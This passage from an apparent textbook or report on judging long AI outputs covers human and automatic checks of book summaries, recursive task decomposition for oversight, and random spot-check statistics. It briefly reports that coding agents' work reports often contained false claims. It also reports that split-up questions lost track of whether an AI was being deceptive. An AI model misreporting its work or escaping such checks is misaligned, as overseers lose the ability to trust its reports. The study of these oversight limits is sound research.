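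To address this, annotators can judge the units and then comment on the output as a whole. A written answer to a narrow question, such as "Does the conclusion follow from the costs?", is more useful than another score out of five, because a second reader can check it. Another score would also bring back the low agreement and the preference for length that Liu and colleagues found. The evaluator also has to decide in advance how a comment can affect the mark. If she averages it with 200 verdicts on claims, a fatal flaw in the reasoning will count for as little as the claim about battery life did. She might instead rule that a confirmed fatal flaw fails the report regardless of its score.

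## Judging book summaries with people who have read the book

Krishna's annotators could become familiar with a 5,000-word story in about 20 minutes. A recent novel of 94,000 words takes about six hours to read at 260 words a minute, and a judge has to finish it before judging whether a summary of a few hundred words is right. If a developer tests five AI systems on 26 novels and hires a new reader for each summary, it pays for almost 800 hours of reading, in addition to the time spent judging.

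Many people have read famous novels, but language models have probably seen those novels, and summaries of them, in training. A good summary of a classic is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would summarize a book it hasn't seen. *FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem and still found judges who knew the books by hiring people who had already read recent books for pleasure.

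### How FABLES worked

Kim and colleagues recruited 14 native English speakers through the freelancing site Upwork and bought electronic copies of 26 books that the recruits had read. Nearly all were novels from 2023 or early 2024. The books averaged 121,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, or roughly 94,000 words. Five models each summarised every book by summarising chunks of the text and merging the results. GPT-4 then divided the 130 summaries into 3,158 claims and reworded each claim so that it could be understood on its own.

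The reader saw the claims beside a searchable copy of the book. She labelled each claim *faithful*, *unfaithful*, *partial support* (the book supports only part of it) or *can't verify*. She gave reasons and quoted the book where she could, then commented on the whole summary, including anything important it had left out. According to the instructions, she should not need to reread the book.

Judging all five summaries of a book took one reader about 11 hours on average and paid $200. That is more than five minutes per claim, compared with 41 seconds per clause in Krishna's study, where annotators did not have to write explanations. Hiring someone who already knew the book saved about six of a possible 17 hours. The saving would be far larger if each reader judged only one summary.

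### Checks on the readers

Kim and colleagues found a second reader for two of the books. The two readers' labels matched on 91% of 115 claims, with a kappa of 0.62. Because most claims were faithful, chance alone would have produced about 77% agreement. The figures are consistent with, for example, each reader doubting 15 claims, 10 of them the same. The readers would then disagree on half of the 20 claims that at least one of them doubted.

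The second check tested whether each reader labelled the same claim consistently. In five of the books, the researchers looked for claims in the first summary a reader had judged that reappeared, in different words, in the last. They found 46 such claims, and the reader had given both versions the same label every time. Careless clicking would not produce this result, but a reader who misremembers an event can give the same wrong label twice. She may also have remembered her earlier answer.

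### What the readers found

Only 4 of the 130 summaries contained nothing but faithful claims in the detailed results, though a footnote gives the number as five. Two of the four came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, although readers accepted only 72% of that model's claims. If its errors were independent, about one in 2,400 summaries of 23 claims would have no errors, and the model wrote only 26 summaries. Either its errors were concentrated in certain books or some readers were more lenient than others. Most books had only one reader, so the data are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

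Claude 3 Opus ranked first of the five models, with 91% of its claims faithful, and the other four scored between 69% and 78%, though this ranking is now of historical interest.

The kinds of error matter more for anyone designing an evaluation today. Kim and colleagues analysed 205 unfaithful claims and found that a direct statement in the book refuted only 37% of them. For example, one summary gave a character a "brief affair" with a man she married, and a keyword search can find the wedding in the book. Refuting another 50% required indirect reasoning, which a keyword search can't do. In one case, a summary said that a character stirred up tensions with a palace server, and the reader had to judge that the scene showed only a man being protective of someone else.

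Readers reported omissions only in their general comments. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo had almost the same share of faithful claims (78%), yet readers complained of omissions in 65% of GPT-4's summaries and 81% of GPT-4 Turbo's. The omission percentages are probably underestimates, since readers did not try to list everything that was missing.

Readers can also leave errors out of their general comments. In a sample entry that Kim and colleagues published with their data, a reader of the romance *Wildfire* wrote that the claims were factual and that the summary gave too much space to the epilogue. But she had labelled the summary's first claim false, because it called the book the first in its series when it is the second. She may have thought the mistake too small to mention, but a developer who collected only her comment would not have learned of it.

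### When the evidence is the whole book

Kim and colleagues asked readers for quotations so that others could check their labels. This worked poorly for broad claims. One reader knew at once whether a book "grapples with the scars of colonialism" but struggled to find a passage that proved it. Another said that an accurate citation for a claim about writing style would be the entire book.

A theme depends on many passages, and each may be weak evidence by itself. If ten scenes touch on colonialism, quoting one does not show that the book as a whole is about colonialism, and quoting a scene about something else does not show that it isn't. False claims about events can be just as hard to settle with a quotation. One summary of the thriller *Yellowface* said that a dead writer's mother confronts the woman who sold her daughter's manuscript. The reader rejected the claim because no such confrontation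 happens, but no single passage shows its absence.

Even where a passage existed, the quotation often used pronouns that only someone who knew the story could follow. When Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo the readers' quotations instead of the full text, its F1 score for identifying unfaithful claims fell from 0.39 to 0.26. F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. A second judge who has not read the book would probably have the same difficulty, so quotations can't replace a second reader.

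### Readers who write the claims

In *One Thousand and One Pairs*, Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) reversed the procedure by having 23 readers write pairs of claims about 67 books, nearly all published in 2023 or 2024. Each pair had one true and one false claim about the same event or character. One pair on the website for the project, NoCha, concerns whether a character in a fantasy novel can work out which kind of portal a key opens. She cannot, because the "key" is really a cure for a poison.

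The 1,001 pairs cost about $3,300, including checks. New readers of six of the books labelled 152 of the claims and agreed with the original label on 148. Agreement was higher than in FABLES partly because the writers had aimed for claims that were clearly true or false. Readers also said how much of the book was needed to judge each of 121 pairs. Of these, 12% needed one or two sentences, 40% a longer passage, and 48% the whole book.

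This design gives the evaluator a reference answer without anyone having to look for errors. It works well for testing a human or automatic checker. It is less informative about summaries, because readers thought of most of the false claims, and a model may make mistakes that would never occur to them.

### What a reader remembers months later

The models wrote the FABLES summaries in February 2024, and several of the books had come out in early 2023, so a reader could have finished one a year before she judged its summaries. By then she might remember the characters and plot only in general terms.

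A reader's general picture of the book is enough to reject a summary that says the wrong couple married. It is less reliable for the order of events, a minor character's motives, or whether the book stated something that she inferred. She can search the text if a claim makes her suspicious, but she may miss a false claim that fits her general picture because she has no reason to search. One summary said that a character's father was pressing him to join the family business, which is plausible for a rich man's son, but the father was paying bribes to get him his dream job. The reader caught that error, and nobody knows how many similar ones other readers missed.

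The 148 matching labels from Karpinska and colleagues suggest that people can judge claims about novels very accurately. But half of the claims in their collection were false, compared with about 8% labelled unfaithful in FABLES. People miss more targets when targets are rare. A researcher could measure the effect of memory by planting false claims in summaries and comparing readers who finished the book last week with readers who finished it last year.

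Memory is more useful for spotting omissions, because someone who has read the novel knows what a summary could have included. But she will tend not to notice when a summary leaves out something she has forgotten.

### Authors as judges

Writers know their own stories well, which makes them good judges of summaries. In *Reading Subtext*, Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had nine writers judge AI summaries of their short stories, 25 in total. The stories were at most 9,900 tokens long and had not appeared online, so the models could not have been trained on them.

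The writers noticed errors that another reader might have missed. In one story, the words "The cold settled into me" imply that the narrator dies on a mountain, but a summary said that he had decided to stay at the summit. However, a writer may also mark a summary down for missing something she meant to say but never put on the page. Readings she did not intend can also be legitimate, and one writer praised a summary for an interpretation that had not occurred to her. Because each story had only one judge, the study cannot show how much the marks depend on the writer's own view of her work.

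The nine writers, expert judges who knew the source perfectly, first rated each summary from 1 to 4 on several qualities. Seven of them then went back and highlighted individual errors. A 4 for faithfulness meant that everything in the summary was correct, yet they later marked an average of 0.89 faithfulness errors in summaries they had given a 4, about the same as the 0.87 in summaries they had given a 3.

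### Three searches of the same summaries

*STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) tested how much the method of judging affects the results, using 96 AI summaries of stories from Reddit. The stories averaged 767 words, about three minutes' reading, so judges didn't have to rely on distant memories.

The pass rate depended heavily on who judged the summaries. In a pilot, workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, passed 97% of them, Upwork workers passed 64%, and the researchers passed 45%.

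The team then compared three methods. In the first, three Upwork workers labelled every sentence, and a summary failed if at least two of them rejected the same sentence. In the second, three of the researchers judged whole summaries and discussed their disagreements until they agreed on a verdict. In the third, GPT-4 suggested possible errors and three other workers decided whether each was real. After reviewing the results, the team concluded that 60 of the 96 summaries contained an error.

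| Method | Faulty summaries found (of 60) | Found by no other method | Sound summaries wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, sentence by sentence | 35 | 2 | 0 |
| Researchers, after discussion | 43 | 4 | 0 |
| Workers with GPT-4's suggestions | 50 | 6 | 15 |

The two zeros result from the team counting every error that the first two methods found as real, so they are not a finding. The sentence-by-sentence workers had a kappa of 0.85, which most researchers would take as a sign of trustworthy labels, but they missed 25 of the 60 faulty summaries. For example, only the third method caught the error in a summary that says a man rejects a woman and insults her. In the story, his husband insults her.

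The overlap between methods gives a rough idea of what all three missed. The workers found 35 faulty summaries and the researchers found 43, with 24 found by both. If the two searches were independent, the total number of faulty summaries would be about 35 × 43/24, or 63. The true number is probably higher, since different readers tend to miss the same errors. If readers miss this much in a three-minute story, the single reader of a novel in FABLES probably accepted some false claims, which would make the models' faithfulness scores too high.

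### Coherence and reader reviews

Evaluators can avoid reading the book by asking a narrower question, such as whether the summary is coherent. This requires only the summary, which takes a few minutes to read. *BooookScore* (2023) had people mark places where summaries of new books were confusing or disjointed, then used their annotations to build an automatic measure of coherence. However, a coherent summary can still include invented events. In another approach, labellers who had not read the book judged summaries of its parts.

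Reader reviews are another cheap source of judgments, at least of novels rather than summaries of them. Yang and Jin (2025), in *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?*, collected average ratings and reviews for 600 new books averaging 121,000 tokens, and compared automatic ways of predicting readers' opinions. Scoring a book in parts and combining the scores, or scoring a summary of the book, worked better than revising one judgment while moving through the text. Scoring in parts was better on details, and scoring a summary was cheaper.

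Book reviewers have usually read the whole book, and they don't have to be paid. But they choose books they expect to like, and their average rating reflects both the quality of the plot and their individual tastes. Reviews can help an evaluator learn whether readers enjoyed an AI-written novel, but reviewers rarely check whether later chapters contradict earlier ones, and they don't assess summaries of the book.

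### Automatic checking in 2025 and 2026

Kim and colleagues also tried to replace their readers with language models. Their best checker, Claude 3 Opus given the entire book, reached an F1 of only 0.58 on unfaithful claims. Checking 723 claims with it cost about $1,070, or $1.48 each, only slightly less than the roughly $1.65 per claim for human readers.

*On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (Wan, Vig and colleagues, 2025) tested automatic checkers on eight collections of summaries that people had already judged. The best checker had an average balanced accuracy (the average of the share of sound summaries passed and the share of faulty ones caught) of 64%, where guessing gives 50%. Reordering the source documents changed its accuracy by up to 8 percentage points. The sources were far shorter than novels, averaging under 8,000 words in every collection.

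*Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (Lee, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 90% agreement between its automatic evaluation and expert judges on book-length texts, at as little as a twenty-fifth of the cost. But a checker that passed every claim by Claude 3 Opus in FABLES would also have agreed with the readers 91% of the time. *Too Long, Didn't Model* (March 2026) found that none of seven leading models kept a stable understanding of a novel beyond 64,000 tokens, about half the length of the average book in FABLES. It does not cover models released since. None of the three studies measures what share of false claims about a whole novel a current model would catch.

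Such a measurement would also need a better reference answer than one reader can provide. Subbiah and colleagues scored an automatic checker modelled on FABLES against labels from the workers who judged sentence by sentence. Its balanced accuracy was 67%, almost the same as the researchers' 69%. Against the merged labels from all three methods, the checker scored 65% and the researchers 86%. Part of that gap arises because the merged labels include every error the researchers had found.

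## Judging the whole through summaries of its parts

Developers can avoid paying people to read whole novels by having them judge the small steps an AI system takes to summarise one. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), using versions of GPT-3, which could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. A program cut each book into passages. The model summarised each passage, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary remained. *Task decomposition* means breaking a task into subtasks small enough for a person to do or judge. It is *recursive* if the subtasks are broken up in the same way.

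| Height | Tasks in an average book | What the model summarises | Longest summary allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 200 | a passage of about 600 tokens | 128 tokens |
| 1 | about 20 | 10 to 13 summaries from height 0 | 192 tokens |
| 2 | about 3 | up to 8 summaries from height 1 | 384 tokens |
| 3 | 1 | the summaries from height 2 | 384 tokens |

These tasks form a tree, with the passages at the bottom and the book's summary at the top, and each task is a *node*. The model's input also included earlier summaries from the same level, to provide some of the story so far.

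A labeller worked on one node at a time. She read the model's input for that node, then either wrote her own summary or compared two of the model's. She considered whether each summary was accurate, coherent and covered the important points, allowing for its length. At height 0 she read the book itself. Higher up she read only the model's summaries and was told to judge the new summary against those, not the book.

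### How much time it saves

Labellers needed more than 12 hours on average to read a whole book and another hour to summarise it, over 50 times as long as a single task in the tree. Wu estimates that in the time labellers would take to produce 100,000 labels on nodes, they could summarise at most 2,000 books.

But the time saved comes from labelling only a few nodes in each book. At the bottom of the tree, a labeller spends about 2.5 minutes reading a passage and 1.5 minutes on a comparison. At that speed, one comparison at each of a book's roughly 224 nodes would take 15 hours, which is longer than reading the book.

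Training on a few nodes can be enough, because the model applies what it learns at one node to others. A model trained only on the opening passages of books and the first summary that joins them did about as well on whole books as one trained on nodes from the entire tree. This is good evidence that local judgments can teach a general skill, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know whether a particular summary is right.

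### The test on forty books

To evaluate the final summaries, Wu and colleagues needed people who had read the books. Two labellers read each of the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads. Each wrote a summary, then rated the other's summary and the models' from 1 to 7.

The two readers agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of two model summaries was better. If neither could declare a tie, they would agree 50% of the time by guessing, so this corresponds to a kappa of almost 0.6. About 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and about 15% scored 5. A score of 6 was similar to the average for a human summary, according to OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021). Most of the model's summaries were much worse. They often read like lists of events and mixed up the characters, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir never mentioned that he had been president.

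Ratings of the full-book summaries were significantly lower than ratings at any level of the tree. A developer who looked only at the labels from individual nodes would therefore have overestimated the system's quality.

### What a judge near the top cannot see

Wu and colleagues attribute the low ratings to errors that accumulate from one level to the next. If each of the four stages has a 0.8 probability of keeping an important fact it receives, the fact has only about a 0.41 probability of surviving all four.

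| Height | Important facts in the input | Important facts in the summary | Share of its input the summary keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 80% | 64% | 80% |
| 2 | 64% | 51% | 80% |
| 3 | 51% | 41% | 80% |

If each of four stages of summarizing keeps 80% of the important facts, the final summary contains 41% of them. A judge who compares it only with the summaries it was made from will find that it kept 80%, and can't detect the facts lost in earlier stages. For the final summary to contain 80% of the important facts, each stage would have to keep about 95%.

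The calculation assumes each fact appears only once. If a fact appears in three passages and each passage's summary has an 80% chance of including it, the chance that all three leave it out is under 1%. Because of this repetition, the summaries are more likely to retain a book's main events than a detail that matters only once.

False statements in lower-level summaries also pass into higher-level ones. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he is asking her to dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage". A labeller at the next level would read about a marriage proposal, so she would accept a summary that repeated it and have to mark one that correctly said "dance" as an error.

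Poor summaries lower in the tree also make judging harder. Wu and colleagues reported, without giving figures, that labellers agreed less when they considered the input summaries less coherent. Training on the full tree didn't improve the results, and the last large model trained this way was noticeably worse than the one before it. Unreliable comparisons near the top may have contributed, but the researchers could not rule out poor tuning, chance or a bug in their code.

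### The assumption behind the tree

The method relies on good local judgments adding up to a good judgment of the whole. This idea comes from *iterated amplification*, which *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed for tasks that no person can judge directly. A person splits a hard question into subquestions, has copies of an AI model answer them, and combines the answers. The developer then trains the model to give the combined answer by itself. The person can then use copies of the improved model on harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

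One example from Christiano and colleagues is close to the official's job. A person comparing two designs for a city's transport system could ask which is more useful, which costs less and what might go wrong with each. She could then split the question of cost into construction, maintenance and disruption. If the design document ran to a hundred pages, she would look only at the parts she needed. Christiano and colleagues hoped that she could keep dividing the question until each piece depended on a few isolated facts.

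Christiano and colleagues expected this to work partly because the split need not be efficient. If ten copies of the model do even slightly better together than one copy does alone, their answer is a useful target for training. An official who has to approve or reject a report needs more than a slight improvement. The experiments also tested only whether a model can learn from a split that works. The five tasks were puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and a program written in advance split them up. Christiano and colleagues say the experiments provide no evidence on whether people can split up interesting real tasks.

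In a closely related method, *recursive reward modelling*, a developer trains AI assistants on easier tasks to help a person judge a harder one. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) gives the example of a system that writes fantasy novels. Reading each novel to give feedback would be slow and expensive, so assistants would help the user evaluate it. In Wu's experiment, the summaries lower in the tree serve the same purpose as the assistants.

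### One step of an argument at a time

The non-profit Ought studied whether people could do such work in small pieces, an approach it called *factored cognition* (Ought, 2018). Ought (2020) then tested the approach on evaluation. An expert read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with a few subclaims and each subclaim with quotations, and a second expert added quotations against the subclaims. Each judge saw one step of the argument, such as a subclaim with its quotations, and estimated how likely that step was to be true. If the judges' combined estimate for any step was too low, the whole claim failed.

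The judges accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones, an accuracy of 69%. When they saw only the claim, they were essentially guessing, and their accuracy was 55%. However, Ought chose the rule for combining estimates after seeing the results, and two other rules gave accuracies of 59% and 55%.

Requiring every step to pass leads judges to reject many sound arguments, a loss much like the one in the tree of summaries. The arguments had 4.2 steps on average. If judges accept each sound step 81% of the time, independently of the other steps, they accept only about 42% of sound arguments, which is the share they accepted here.

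Ought also examined nine false claims that judges accepted under one of the other rules. In eight, the judges had overlooked missing evidence. In one case, a reviewer stressed a film's political statements and was excited that people were seeing it despite a ban in China. The judges accepted the claim that he was glad its political message was spreading, when he was actually excited about its artistic treatment of history. The subclaims seemed to support the conclusion, and the second expert could not point out the gap because no quotation stated it.

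### Clues that no single part contains

Ought found other evidence that a quotation could not convey. One review described a series of small humiliations in a character's life. No single sentence indicated much about the film's quality, but the paragraph as a whole was favourable.

Wu and colleagues raise the same problem for novels. Suppose a writer shows two characters falling in love through 40 small gestures, and each gesture has a 5% chance of getting into the summary of its passage, so that on average two get in. Whoever judges the summary at the next level sees two isolated gestures and can't tell from them that the characters fall in love, even though every labeller at the level below was right to think a single gesture was too minor to include.

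Summaries can also go wrong when later text changes the significance of an earlier passage. In a detective novel, a remark on page 30 may turn out on page 300 to identify the murderer, but the model summarises page 30 with the help of earlier summaries and without access to later pages. The bus report could have the same problem if a footnote near the end says that all the costs exclude chargers.

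Some questions may also need an idea that doesn't arise from working through smaller ones. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) warns that amplification would fall short on tasks that require flashes of insight if groups of people answering subquestions cannot reproduce those insights. For example, an engineer might suddenly realise that the report compares buses on routes the city is about to close. A list of subquestions would reveal this only if someone had thought to include the routes.

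Even a sensible split can leave subtasks on which experts disagree. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) still considers splitting useful if each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole, but warns that doubts about the parts may be correlated and therefore hard to combine. If ten judgments are each typically off by 20 points and their errors are independent, their average is off by about 6. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because all ten judges trust the same forecast of electricity prices, the average is off by about 15.

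### Going back to the book

Wu and colleagues suggest that labellers could consult the original text whenever the summaries were confusing or contradictory. They didn't try this because their models could read only a little text at once and because it would have made the labellers' task harder. The limit on text length has largely gone, since Kim and colleagues could give a model an entire novel in 2024.

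*Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) tested a version of this remedy on the model writing the summaries instead of the judge. At each level, a program retrieved relevant passages from the source, and the model used them alongside or instead of the lower-level summaries. This generally made the final summaries more faithful, though people checked the summaries of only one book. *SPD-RAG* (2026), a system that gives each document in a collection its own AI agent, uses the same technique.

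A judge with access to the book could settle the question of the dance in a minute, if she thought to look. OpenAI lists as one advantage of the tree that an event in a summary can be traced back to its place in the book. Tracing helps her check what the summary includes, but not find a fact that was lost at the first stage, because the summary has no mention of it to trace.

A developer can also reduce the loss by having the model merge summaries in a tree instead of adding passages one by one to a running summary. With 200 passages, a running summary requires the model to rewrite the contents of the first passage 199 times. Even if each rewrite has a 99% chance of keeping a fact, only 14% of the facts from that passage survive, compared with 97% after three rounds of merging in a tree. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmentation as Synthesis* (2026) recommends merging in a tree for this reason.

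Adding stages does not always lose more information, because a model may do better with less to merge at once. *IOAgent* (2026), a system that diagnoses slow data access on supercomputers, merges its findings two at a time. In one example with four summaries, this kept important points and their sources that were lost when all four were merged at once. The example used an older, weaker model, Llama-3-70B.

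### Learning where to split

Wu's program split books into sections by length, at breaks in the text where it could. Moving the splits changed the final summaries significantly, even when nothing else changed. A better method might keep a whole scene together, such as the ball in *Pride and Prejudice*, and Wu and colleagues suggest that a model could learn such a method.

In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), people improved the split by finding where a system had gone wrong and changing its steps. The method that worked best on questions about participants in medical trials was also the best of those tried on questions about research papers, where it clearly beat simpler methods that scored 38% and 55%. But people can repair a split only after they notice that an answer is wrong, and for a long report that may require reading all of it. A better split would not help with the love story in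 40 gestures either, since the clues run through the whole book.

### When the question disappears

For some narrow measurements, researchers can prove that partial judgments combine correctly. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) considers questions too broad for any single expert, who may know only that one of the answers is wrong. Suppose each question has four options and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. If an AI system chooses the option the expert ruled out 10% of the time, it must be wrong about 30% of the time, so its accuracy is about 70%. This estimate is unbiased even though no expert knows any of the right answers. It measures the system's average accuracy but doesn't identify most of the wrong answers.

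*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) tested splitting on a wider range of questions, using 191 on which the AI model GPT-5-mini had low confidence. The model divided each question into about nine subtasks, answered them, and passed those with low-confidence answers to people without specialist training. It then combined all the answers.

| Questions about | Change in accuracy |
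|---|---|
| Long texts (QuALITY) | +25 points |
| Very hard academic problems (Humanity's Last Exam) | +18 points |
| Facts that people can search for (FACTS Search) | +10 points |
| Deception (three collections) | 0 |
| Advanced science (GPQA Diamond) | −41.7 points |

The questions came from eight collections, so each result is based on few questions. The gain on long texts is also weak evidence about human judgment, because the model passed only 0.5% of those subtasks to people. It gave people almost half of the subtasks for searchable facts, so the 10-point gain there is better evidence that people can contribute by judging parts.

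The failure on deception is the most worrying for anyone who judges long records of what an AI system did. People had to decide whether an AI system in a conversation was behaving suspiciously. GPT-5-mini split the conversations by topic, so a conversation about gardening produced subtasks about gardening advice. People could have answered every subtask correctly without considering whether the system was being deceptive. Xu and colleagues propose instructing the model to preserve the original question when it divides a task. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (October 2026) still lists how to preserve it as an open problem.

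## Checking a random sample

A judge who can't check every part of an output can check a random sample of them. Suppose the AI system writes a longer bus report with 300 claims, 6 of them wrong. At three minutes a claim, checking all of them would take the official 15 hours. She has an hour and a half, so she numbers the claims, lets a computer pick 30 at random, and checks those against their sources. This is a *spot check*, in which the judge fully examines a sample instead of the whole output.

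If a report has *N* claims of which *K* are wrong, and she draws *n*, the chance that her sample contains exactly *k* wrong ones follows the hypergeometric distribution:

P(*k*) = C(*K*, *k*) × C(*N* − *K*, *n* − *k*) / C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The chance of drawing no wrong claim is easier to see as a product. The first wrong claim stays out of the sample with probability 270/300, the second then stays out with probability 269/299, and so on:

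P(0) = 270/300 × 269/299 × 268/298 × 267/297 × 266/296 × 265/295 = 0.53

So she will probably see no wrong claim. She has a 36% chance of drawing one and an 11% chance of drawing more. If she projects the share in her sample to the whole report, she will usually estimate 0, 10 or 20 wrong claims. The estimates average 6 over many samples, but no single sample of 30 can produce that number.

| Wrong claims among 300 | None in a sample of 30 | None found in 30 by a reader who catches 70% | None in a sample of 60 |
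|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 93% | 80% |
| 6 | 53% | 65% | 26% |
| 15 | 20% | 33% | 3% |
| 30 | 4% | 10% | 0.1% |

Random samples are much better for estimating how often a system makes errors than for showing that one report has none. Coding agents usually describe their work to the developer when they finish. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 500 sessions between developers and agents, took one such description from each where they could, and compared it with the record of the work. Of 435 descriptions, 162 (37%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim. For a simple random sample of that size, the 95% confidence interval is about 33% to 42%.

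Yang and colleagues set aside sixteen more descriptions because they couldn't tell whether these were within the study's scope. The FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 530* (2009), a British auditing standard, requires auditors to count an item as an error if they cannot test it by any suitable means. Applying that rule to the sixteen descriptions would raise the 37% to 39%.

Sampling is attractive for very long outputs because the length of the output hardly affects the precision of an estimated error rate. A random sample of 30 claims gives about as precise an estimate for a 3,000-claim report as for a 300-claim one. But the chance that the sample includes a particular claim is only 1% for the longer report, compared with 10% for the shorter one.

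### What a clean sample leaves open

Suppose all 30 claims turn out to be true. To find the highest error rate *p* that is still plausible, the official can ask at what rate a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. The upper 95% bound is therefore about 3/*n*, which is known as the *rule of three*. For a sample of 30 claims, the bound is 10%. The exact calculation for a report of 300 claims gives 27 wrong ones, or 9%, so she can't tell from her clean sample whether the report has no errors or 27.

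Researchers sometimes conclude more from an error-free sample than it supports. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), two experts reviewed 24 randomly chosen decisions that a language model had made about clinical trial data, and confirmed them all. Partly on this basis, the researchers concluded that their method was about as accurate as fully manual double-blind annotation. But 24 decisions without an error only put an upper bound of about 12% on the error rate. The sample also excluded the 40 decisions with the lowest confidence, of which the experts confirmed only 35, so the bound applies only to the remaining, easier decisions.

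A bound of 10% may be good enough for a background briefing, but it is no use if an error in a single claim, such as the battery life, would overturn the recommendation. The chance of drawing that claim is *n*/*N*, so the official must check 285 of the 300 claims to have a 95% chance of drawing it, which saves her 45 minutes out of 15 hours. Sampling helps more when she needs to find any one of several errors. To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one of the six errors, she must check 117 claims, which takes just under six hours. Krishna's annotators could rank summaries fairly well from half their clauses, but ranking does not require finding any particular error.

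### When the reader misses an error she has drawn

PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on audit sampling, distinguishes *sampling risk* from *nonsampling risk*. Sampling risk is the chance that the sample leads to a different conclusion than the same test applied to every item. Nonsampling risk covers everything else, including the chance that an auditor examines a misstatement and fails to recognise it. A bigger sample reduces only sampling risk. An official who catches 70% of errors has a 30% chance of missing the fatal claim even if she checks all 300.

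Let *d* be the share of the errors in her sample that she catches. The chance that she finds nothing is then

Σ P(*k*) × (1 − *d*)^*k* ≈ (1 − *dn*/*N*)^*K* = 0.93⁶ = 0.65

and the rule of three becomes 3/(*dn*), or about 14%. If she catches only 20%, the bound rises to 50%. And if nobody knows *d*, a clean result sets no bound at all, as *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out about automatic checkers of AI agents that handle transactions.

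Human reviewers can make many errors, although the PCAOB considers that good planning and supervision can make nonsampling risk negligible. In *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, 30 reviewers judged whether medical cases involved an adverse event. On average, they caught an estimated 65% of the cases with an adverse event and correctly passed 82% of those without one, but individual detection rates ranged from 6% to 93%. These estimates come from a statistical model of the reviewers' verdicts because the researchers had no independent reference answer. An official who performed like the average reviewer would flag five or six of her 30 claims, and nearly all of those flags would be wrong.

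A second formula corrects for both kinds of mistake. If the true error rate is θ, and the reader correctly passes a share *s* of the true claims, she will flag a share

*a* = *d*θ + (1 − *s*)(1 − θ)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this for θ:

θ = (*a* + *s* − 1) / (*d* + *s* − 1)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. With *d* = 0.7 and *s* = 0.99, if 2% of a report's claims are wrong, the official flags an average of 2.38% of claims over many samples, and the formula recovers the 2%. In a single sample, the formula can give an impossible result, such as −1.4% when the official flags nothing.

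The corrected rate is less reliable when the checker is weak, because the denominator approaches zero and magnifies sampling error (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). For the average medical reviewer the denominator is 0.47, so each percentage point of sampling error becomes about two. Poor estimates of *d* and *s* also make the corrected rate unreliable. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one collection of films had only three examples of one of the two classes, and three of its four corrected rates came out below zero.

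*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles this uncertainty better. It estimates an automatic classifier's *d* from 70 cases (61 right) and its *s* from 94 (91 right), then calculates an interval by randomly varying both figures and the set of papers 10,000 times. This method still assumes that the classifier was equally accurate on all 65,704 pairs of comments it judged.

In a spot check, the official flags few claims, so it is simpler to ask a colleague to recheck each one and remove most of the false alarms. She then only has to divide the share of confirmed errors by *d*, which she can estimate roughly from planted errors. If *d* is 0.7, one confirmed error in 30 claims suggests that 1/(30 × 0.7), or about 5%, of the report's claims are wrong.

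### Accepting, rejecting and stopping early

Since the 1920s, when engineers including Harold Dodge developed *acceptance sampling*, factories have used random samples to decide whether to accept goods. An inspector tests some items from a lot and accepts the lot if the number of defects doesn't exceed a limit. The chance of rejecting a good lot is called the *producer's risk*, and the chance of accepting a bad one is called the *consumer's risk*.

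If the official accepts a report only when her sample of 30 claims has no errors, and she catches every error in the sample, she will accept a report with errors in 10% of its claims just 4% of the time. But she will also reject a report with errors in 2% of its claims 47% of the time. Whether that is too strict depends on what she has to do after rejecting a report. Frequent rejections are manageable if she only has to ask the system for another draft, but not if she has to check the other 270 claims herself.

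Auditors use similar limits. In a PCAOB example, an auditor who will tolerate a 5% deviation rate may accept the risk after finding no deviations in 60 items. This agrees with the rule of three (3/60 = 5%). Two or more deviations would be too many.

She can often decide sooner by checking claims one at a time and using a *stopping rule*. To tell a 2% error rate from a 10% one, she starts at zero, adds ln(0.10/0.02) = 1.61 for each wrong claim, and subtracts ln(0.98/0.90) = 0.085 for each correct one. She accepts the report when the total falls to −2.94 and rejects it when the total reaches 2.94. These limits keep the risk of rejecting a report with a 2% error rate, and the risk of accepting one with a 10% error rate, to about 5% each.

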